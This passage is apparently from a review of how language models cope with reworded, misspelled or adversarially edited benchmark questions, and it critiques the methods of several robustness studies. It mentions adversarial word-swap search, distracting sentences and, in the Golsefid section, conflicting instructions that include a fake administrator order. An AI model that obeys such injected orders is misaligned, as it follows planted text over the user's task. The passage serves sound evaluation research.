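Repeated runs show whether an edit affects a model's answers, but not whether the edit's content is responsible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer on 14.1%, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias.

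In a reanalysis of a study of medical advice that had edited the patient's gender or the tone of the text, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model had effects larger than the variation between repeated runs. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase that changed about as many words. Matching the number of changed words matters because, on two of the three tasks, the share of changed answers rose from about 5% to 13% as the paraphrases went from changing 5% of the text to changing 60%. The study had only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects. Some paraphrases may also have altered the meaning, which would make the comparison too strict.

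Showing that a model is oversensitive doesn't require this second control, but a narrower claim does, such as that the model has trouble with synonyms. To support that claim, synonym swaps should cause more flips than other harmless edits of the same size.

### What a search for failures selects

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, compared random changes with model-guided search on Yelp reviews. Their search swapped about 10% of the words, choosing whichever swaps did most to mislead one model. This is the accuracy of four classifiers when the target was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads text word by word:

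| Model tested | Original reviews | Random changes | Swaps chosen to fool the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| Word-based convolutional network | 94.2% | 94.7% | 85.2% |
| Character-based convolutional network | 94.9% | 93.1% | 91.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 88.0% | 86.8% | 81.1% |

People classified the altered reviews about as well as the originals, so invalid items probably don't explain most of the LSTM's fall in accuracy. But 33.2% is its accuracy on the worst swaps available, so 94.5% is a better guide to how it copes with ordinary variation. Search can make a rare weakness look universal. If each rewording has a 5% chance of causing an error, independently of the others, a search that tries 50 will find an error on 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of questions.

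The other three classifiers lost only 4 to 9 points on the same reviews. A ranking based on those reviews would put the LSTM far below the rest just because it was the target. Some attacks transfer better to other models. The single version of Match-LSTM scored 71.4 F1 on the original passages, 39.0 when Jia and Liang added distracting sentences picked at random, and 32.7 when they added ones chosen to fool BiDAF Ensemble. Their sentences were grammatical and exploited a tendency the models shared, which is probably why they transferred.

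Search also concentrates invalid items. In the example at the start of this section, with *g* = 0, the model fails 25% of the items, and 15 of those 25 points come from invalid ones. Invalid items would make up 60% of a "hard" subset built from its failures, compared with 15% of the full set.

Image benchmarks show the same effect on a large scale. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that other researchers had carefully relabelled. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of the images, 28% of those that one standard classifier missed, and 61% of those that all 66 missed. Each time a stricter filter halved the remaining images, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. Selecting items that several models fail therefore makes the set less specific to one model but increases the share of wrong labels.

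Text datasets also contain wrong labels. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) examined the 45 film-review sentences whose labels a 70-billion-parameter model gave the lowest probability, and found that 75% of those labels were wrong. In *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of altered sentences and questions, at least four out of five people agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. That strict standard also rejects items that are merely ambiguous, but a builder who had skipped the human check would mostly have measured bad labels.

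Checking the examples after the search can undo much of this. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that a classifier got wrong and people then screened to keep the clear ones. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

### Why did the model fail?

A fall that remains after all these checks is real, but it can have several causes. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 50 new versions of each of 100 grade-school maths problems by changing the names and numbers and recomputing the answers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

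ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* notes that some of the new problems have harder arithmetic. In one, the total number of toys was originally 62, but the new versions use totals between 100 and 500. The post estimates that a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, would do all the arithmetic in this problem correctly 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original and 82.1% with the new ones. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points, although one problem can't represent all 100. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

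The post found a significant fall for only 3 of the 25 models, but without results for individual questions, it could only use an unpaired test. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and allowed for the difficulty of each problem. They found significant changes in eight models' scores, but four of these changes were no longer significant when they also accounted for the size of the numbers. With only 100 underlying problems, the evidence is weak, so those four models may still have been affected.

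Długosz and colleagues then changed how the models had to answer. When phi-2 wrote a program and left the arithmetic to the computer, its score no longer fell significantly, which suggests that it could set up the problems but not do the arithmetic. The score of gemma-2-9b fell significantly only when the prompt included the standard worked examples, and larger numbers made little difference. They attribute this to patterns learnt in training, but say that extreme sensitivity to the prompt's format could also explain it.

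For reworded questions about a passage, there are at least four rival explanations:

- **Memorised wording.** The model saw the original question in training and recalls its answer.
- **Word overlap.** The model looks for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Jia and Liang found a four-word sequence from the passage in 41.5% of the questions that BiDAF Ensemble still got right after they added a distracting sentence, but in only 21.0% of those it got wrong.
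- **Harder vocabulary.** The substitute is rarer than the word it replaces, and the model doesn't know it well.
- **Unusual tokens.** Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an edit can produce an unfamiliar sequence of them. Tran gives examples in which a doubled space turns a right answer into a wrong one.

The Ellwick passage, in which "the town council paid for" the bridge, can illustrate a control that separates them. The original question is "Who paid for the bridge?" and the gold answer is "the town council".

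| Version | What changes | Which explanation predicts failure? |
|---|---|---|
| "Who funded the bridge?" | less overlap, common word | word overlap |
| "Who bankrolled the bridge?" | less overlap, rare word | word overlap or vocabulary |
| "Who funded the bridge?", with "funded" in the passage too | overlap restored | neither |
| "Who paid for the bridge?", with a doubled space | tokens only | unusual tokens |

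A model that fails on "bankrolled" but not on "funded" probably has trouble with the rarer word. One that fails on both, but recovers when the passage also contains "funded", is relying on word overlap between the question and the passage. Rare words often split into several tokens, so the failure could come from either vocabulary or tokenisation. Doubling a space helps to separate the two because it can change the tokens without changing the words, though an extra space may not affect a model in the same way as a rare word.

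To test for memorisation, the builder applies the same edits to two sets of questions, one from the public benchmark and one newly written and equally difficult. If rewording lowers the score only on the public set, the model was probably recalling the original wording. Each version needs enough questions for a paired test, and several runs per question.

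## How do current language models fare on reworded questions?

In 2026 studies, careful paraphrasing usually lowers a language model's average score by about 5 points or less. Typos, stray spaces and odd formatting often lower it more, and individual answers change far more often than one would expect from the averages. Several of the larger reported drops probably have causes other than rewording. The newest large model in these studies is GPT-5.4, so they do not cover the leading models of December 2026.

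### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues at Meta built Brittlebench, which applies fifteen kinds of edit to existing benchmarks. The October 2026 version sorts them into four groups:

- **Word-level edits:** typos, deleted stop words, extra spaces, and words run together or split.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- **Additions:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
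- **Paraphrases by GPT-4o:** one changes words, one changes sentence structure, and one is free.

The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate science), MathQA (word problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles).

To check validity, GPT-5 was used to judge 2,400 items with the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words). It rated 99.8% as keeping the crucial information. The five failures included damage to phrases such as "greater than". Three experts also labelled 35 items for each benchmark and edit, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94.0% of the time.

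If the judge almost never marks an item as broken, nearly all of its 6% disagreement with people must come from items that people considered broken and the judge passed. The true share of broken items among these four edits may therefore be closer to 6% than to 0.2%. The typo setting is also harsh, giving each word a 50% chance of an error.

These are the results for five of the eight models, in percentage points lost:

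| | Word-level edits | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each figure is the drop in score from the most harmful edit in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks, so a typical edit does less damage. Claude's 6.49-point drop comes from inserting random runs of spaces, while typos lowered its score by 4.28 points and split words by 1.90. GPT-5's 9.32-point drop comes from typos. The paraphrase that changes words, which is the edit closest to a synonym swap, lowered Claude's score by 0.08 points and GPT-5's by 4.83.

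GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably explains why it scored only 73.97% on the original questions, well below the much smaller Qwen3 32B at 81.53%. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well the model can perform at its best. The figures also vary a lot between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrase loss ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

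#### The 21% fall

The paper's headline figure is a drop in average performance of as much as about 21%. The closest match in its results is Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when the text was put in quotation marks. With worked examples in the prompt, the same edit lowered its score from 33.13% to 10.67%. That is below the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options, so the model must often have failed to give its answer in the required form, a letter inside a tag. This failure matters to anyone using the model, but it isn't evidence that the model misunderstood the question.

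Word-level edits to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92%. The model copied the broken words into its programs, writing "numbe r" for the variable "number", so the programs wouldn't run.

The results on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, are also hard to interpret. In Brittlebench, Llama 3.3 70B scored only 53.75% on the original problems, and the additions raised its score by nearly 12 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% for the same model on 100 GSM8K problems. Brittlebench's prompt or scoring therefore probably lowered the model's score even on the unedited problems.

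#### Rankings

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit, and the order changed in 63% of cases. This includes swaps between models that were almost tied. Rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, better reflects the size of the changes. It averaged 0.87 for the word-changing paraphrase, about what two swaps between neighbouring models would produce. For added line breaks it averaged 0.63, low enough that a model could move several places.

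#### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

Brittlebench also splits the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(*Y*) = variance between questions of their average *Y* + average variance of *Y* within a question.

The first part is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard, and the second is large when a model answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

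Suppose a model correctly answers all four versions of one question and two of the four versions of another. Its accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The within-question variance is 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, which averages 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or 67%.

Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude and GPT-5. These figures are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, so any random variation counts as an effect of wording. The brittleness score, which is this share of variance, can also mislead when used to compare models. A model that answered correctly 99% of the time across fifteen versions of each question would have a brittleness score above 90% if each error fell on a different question.

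### Does reasoning help?

Romanou and colleagues tested the effect of step-by-step reasoning on only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, using typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. These edits lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%), so reasoning made the model slightly more accurate and only a little more robust. GPT-5 also rated the written reasoning slightly worse on the edited questions. The accuracy scores are higher than Claude's 78.64% in the main test partly because this analysis pools all the questions and leaves out those where software couldn't extract an answer.

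Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect in GPT-5.4. In a tenth of the words in questions from GSM8K and three other benchmarks, they replaced one character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by 9.3 points with reasoning turned off and by 14.7 with it set to high. They tested this model on 100 examples, compared with 1,000 per benchmark for the open models, so the gap between the two settings is uncertain, but there is no sign that reasoning helped.

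The evidence on Qwen3 is mixed as well. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, long reasoning made the Qwen3 models more accurate and more consistent on average across two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. The same group, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), later found in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* that long reasoning lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.0 points and the share of questions answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points. Reasoning may help more with calculation than with recall, but neither study isolates that difference.

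### Typos that change the answer

The typos that Zhu and colleagues describe as preserving meaning can change numbers. Hitting a neighbouring key can turn 5 into 6, and swapping two characters can turn 14 into 41. The altered problem is still readable but has a different answer, so a model that solves it correctly gets no credit.

Zhu and colleagues found that, among GSM8K problems that four open models had originally solved, swapping characters caused a wrong answer 77% of the time when the swap hit a number and 33% of the time when it didn't. Much of the 77% must come from invalid items, since changing a number can change the correct answer, though Zhu and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the models. The 33% suggests that misspelled words cause real errors too. The invalid items also partly explain why they found that spell-checkers and repair prompts don't reliably restore accuracy,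 since the original number can't be recovered from the altered problem. Brittlebench avoids the worst of this problem by protecting equations and mathematical expressions from typos.

Misspellings seem to matter less when a passage supplies the missing information. On 100 items from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, Llama 3.3 70B scored 88% without typos and 89% with either neighbouring-key errors or swapped characters. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, its score fell from 95% to 90% with neighbouring-key errors and to 79% with swapped characters.

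*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve older open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It added typos, doubled letters or removed letters in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. On MMLU, accuracy fell as the errors increased, and Phi-3.5-mini lost the most, up to 10.6 points with typos. Phi-4 lost 9.79 points on MUSR, a set of reasoning problems based on long stories. Gemma 2 2B improved slightly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, perhaps because its original accuracy was close to chance. Model size did not reliably predict robustness.

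Their validity check compares word frequencies and sentence vectors before and after the edits, and neither would detect a changed word that alters the meaning. In one of their examples, "happens when someone concludes" became "happens which slmeone concludes", so the edits replaced one word and misspelled another. A reader can still recover the meaning there, but nobody appears to have checked whether that is true of the whole set.

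Kodavali and Singh also changed the answer options. Accuracy fell most when they replaced the correct option with "None of these". This edit deliberately changes the correct answer to "None of these", so the falls shouldn't count as sensitivity to wording. On MUSR, where questions have few options, accuracy rose instead, apparently because the models favour "None of these" when there are only two or three choices.

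### Stable averages, unstable answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* shows that a model's average score can stay the same even when its results on individual questions change. It tested 13 models on paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini that had passed both a model judge and an entailment check. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when each question was scored by its most common result across all wordings, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions.

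Some of those changes involve a model declining to answer, which the factual benchmarks record separately from a wrong answer. Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, on the original wording and on average across wordings. Its results still changed with the wording on 9% of questions, so it must have been switching between wrong answers and declining to answer. GPT-4.1 was steadier. On GSM8K, its most common result across wordings differed from its original result on 3.1% of questions, though its answers were not the same for every wording on 15%.

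Faghih and colleagues extended this to more than twenty models, including GPT-5.4-Mini, and six benchmarks. They call a question brittle for a model if the model answers some wordings of it correctly and others incorrectly. For the median model, the share of brittle questions was 55% on TruthfulQA, 37% on MMLU, and 20% to 24% on the two maths benchmarks.

Random variation doesn't explain this. In a separate test, four models answered seven wordings of each question five times each. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings were more likely to be one correct and one incorrect than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording.

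Bad paraphrases may explain more of the brittleness. People agreed with the automatic equivalence check on 97% to 98% of the 1,072 pairs they labelled, but one bad paraphrase can make a question look brittle. If 2.5% of paraphrases were bad and the errors were independent, 18% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one bad paraphrase (1 − 0.975⁸). That is almost as large as the brittle share on the maths benchmarks. Bad paraphrases probably make fewer questions than that look brittle, because they are likely to cluster on the same difficult questions and a model can sometimes still give the expected answer.

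How consistently a model answers different wordings of a question can matter more than its average accuracy. On a benchmark of tool use, GPT-5.4-Mini and the tiny Qwen3 1.7B had nearly equal average accuracy across wordings, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely to get all five wordings of a request right and 6.8 points less likely to get at least one right. GPT-5.4-Mini is therefore the better choice for a user who needs a dependable answer, while Qwen3 1.7B might be better for someone who can retry and recognise a correct answer.

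### One hundred problems in 4,473 versions

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) generated 5,673 variants of the 100 arithmetic problems used in GSM-Symbolic, applying seven kinds of change at five levels each. Six kinds should leave the answer unchanged, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable. Of these variants, 4,473 passed checks by software and language models.

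Golsefid reports a weighted accuracy, in which each variant counts in proportion to the share of its text that changed:

stability = Σ (correctness × share changed) / Σ (share changed).

These are the results for five of the answer-preserving kinds, with ordinary accuracy on the original problems in the first row:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
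| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Misspellings and noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| Extra background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.561 |

Paraphrasing did little harm at any level, even to the weakest model. The two strongest models also did well despite misspellings and irrelevant text. All four did worse when the problem came with a conflicting instruction, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake order from an administrator. But a model that follows such an instruction may have understood the problem, so these instructions test which part of a prompt the model follows.

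The 389 unanswerable variants gave much less even results. The score is the average rating of how well the models recognised that a question had no answer:

| Why the problem has no answer | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 0.92–0.95 |
| It cites invented evidence | 0.78–0.90 |
| Nobody can know the value yet | 0.36–0.74 |
| It involves an invented entity | 0.33–0.67 |
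| Its premise is impossible | 0.07–0.47 |

When a question had an impossible premise, such as a baker giving away 12 of her 9 rolls (an invented example), the three larger models nearly always did the arithmetic and returned a number. They scored 0.07 or 0.08, while the small Phi-4-mini scored 0.47. The prompt asked for a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, but the same prompt didn't stop the models from objecting when information was missing.

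These impossible problems are all at level 5, and they distort the overall results. o4-mini's accuracy falls from 0.98 on the original problems to 0.65 at that level, although the model handles heavy paraphrasing and misspelling almost perfectly.

No humans checked the variants or the ratings. GPT-4o mini, one of the four models under test, rated the responses to the unanswerable problems. The entailment check for paraphrases only required the paraphrase to imply the original, so one with an extra condition could pass, and detecting the addition was left to a model judge.

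### New names and number formats

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, made some of the smallest possible edits to 677 GSM8K problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 and the format of the numbers in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted flips:

| | New names | New number format | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
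| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates are very high for such harmless edits, and the one for Mistral is hard to believe. Han and colleagues later count 305 Mistral failures, or 45.1% of all 677 pairs, so the rates are shares of all the problems, not just those the model first solved. For 63.1% to flip, Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals. Zhu and colleagues found that a slightly newer version of the same model solved only 39.7% of GSM8K problems. The prompts and samples differ, but a likelier explanation is that the count includes changes from one wrong answer to another, or that the scoring mishandled some answers.

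Han and colleagues also don't report how many wrong answers became right after rewording, so the net change in accuracy is unknown. Their finding that changing number formats causes more failures than changing names holds for all three models and may well be right. Their experiments on the models' internal workings suggest that similar failures can have different causes. For 60 failures per model, they copied internal values from the original problem into the processing of the reworded one. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen.

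### Compared with 2017 to 2020

Irrelevant text seems to distract current models less than it did earlier ones. Jia and Liang's distracting sentences more than halved the average score of the reading systems they tested, whereas the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed when Golsefid added irrelevant sentences. But Golsefid's sentences only had to be plausible and irrelevant, so they are less distracting than ones that reuse the question's words and offer a false answer.

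More tempting distractions still make models less accurate. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added a misleading, irrelevant passage to 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam and tested 38 models. The probability that a model's written reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 0.579 to 0.459. The loss of accuracy was no smaller for models that reason by default.

Paraphrasing still lowers scores by about as much as it did in 2019. BERT lost about 3 points that year on Gan and Ng's human-checked questions, and GPT-4.1 lost 4.3 points on GSM8K in *Same Question, Different Answers*. These similar drops don't show that models haven't improved, because the tasks and scoring differ. BERT had trained on SQuAD and could copy each answer from a passage, while GPT-4.1 had to solve a problem. BERT earned partial credit for overlapping words, and the models in Brittlebench could guess the right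 option. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also be easier to read than the originals, which would make rewording seem less harmful than it is.

None of the newer studies found a drop close to the 66 points that Lin and colleagues reported for ELECTRA after synonym swaps. Given the doubts about their result, this is weak evidence of progress.

Language models still have a clear weakness in ignoring changes that should alter the answer. BERT often ignored such changes in 2020, and o4-mini calculates answers to problems with impossible premises. Their failure rates aren't comparable, because Welbl and colleagues searched for edits that would fool BERT, while Golsefid didn't select variants based on whether a model failed. BERT had also learned from thousands of examples when to abstain, while o4-mini was prompted to give a number.

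A direct comparison would require running current models on the old test items, including Gan and Ng's 1,118 reworded questions and Jia and Liang's altered passages. Kostić and colleagues came closer than most by rewording SQuAD, but they changed the passages as well as the questions. People or a reliable model judge would have to score the answers, since exact-match scoring would be unfair to current models. The old questions have also been public for years, so a current model might do well on the originals because it recognises them.
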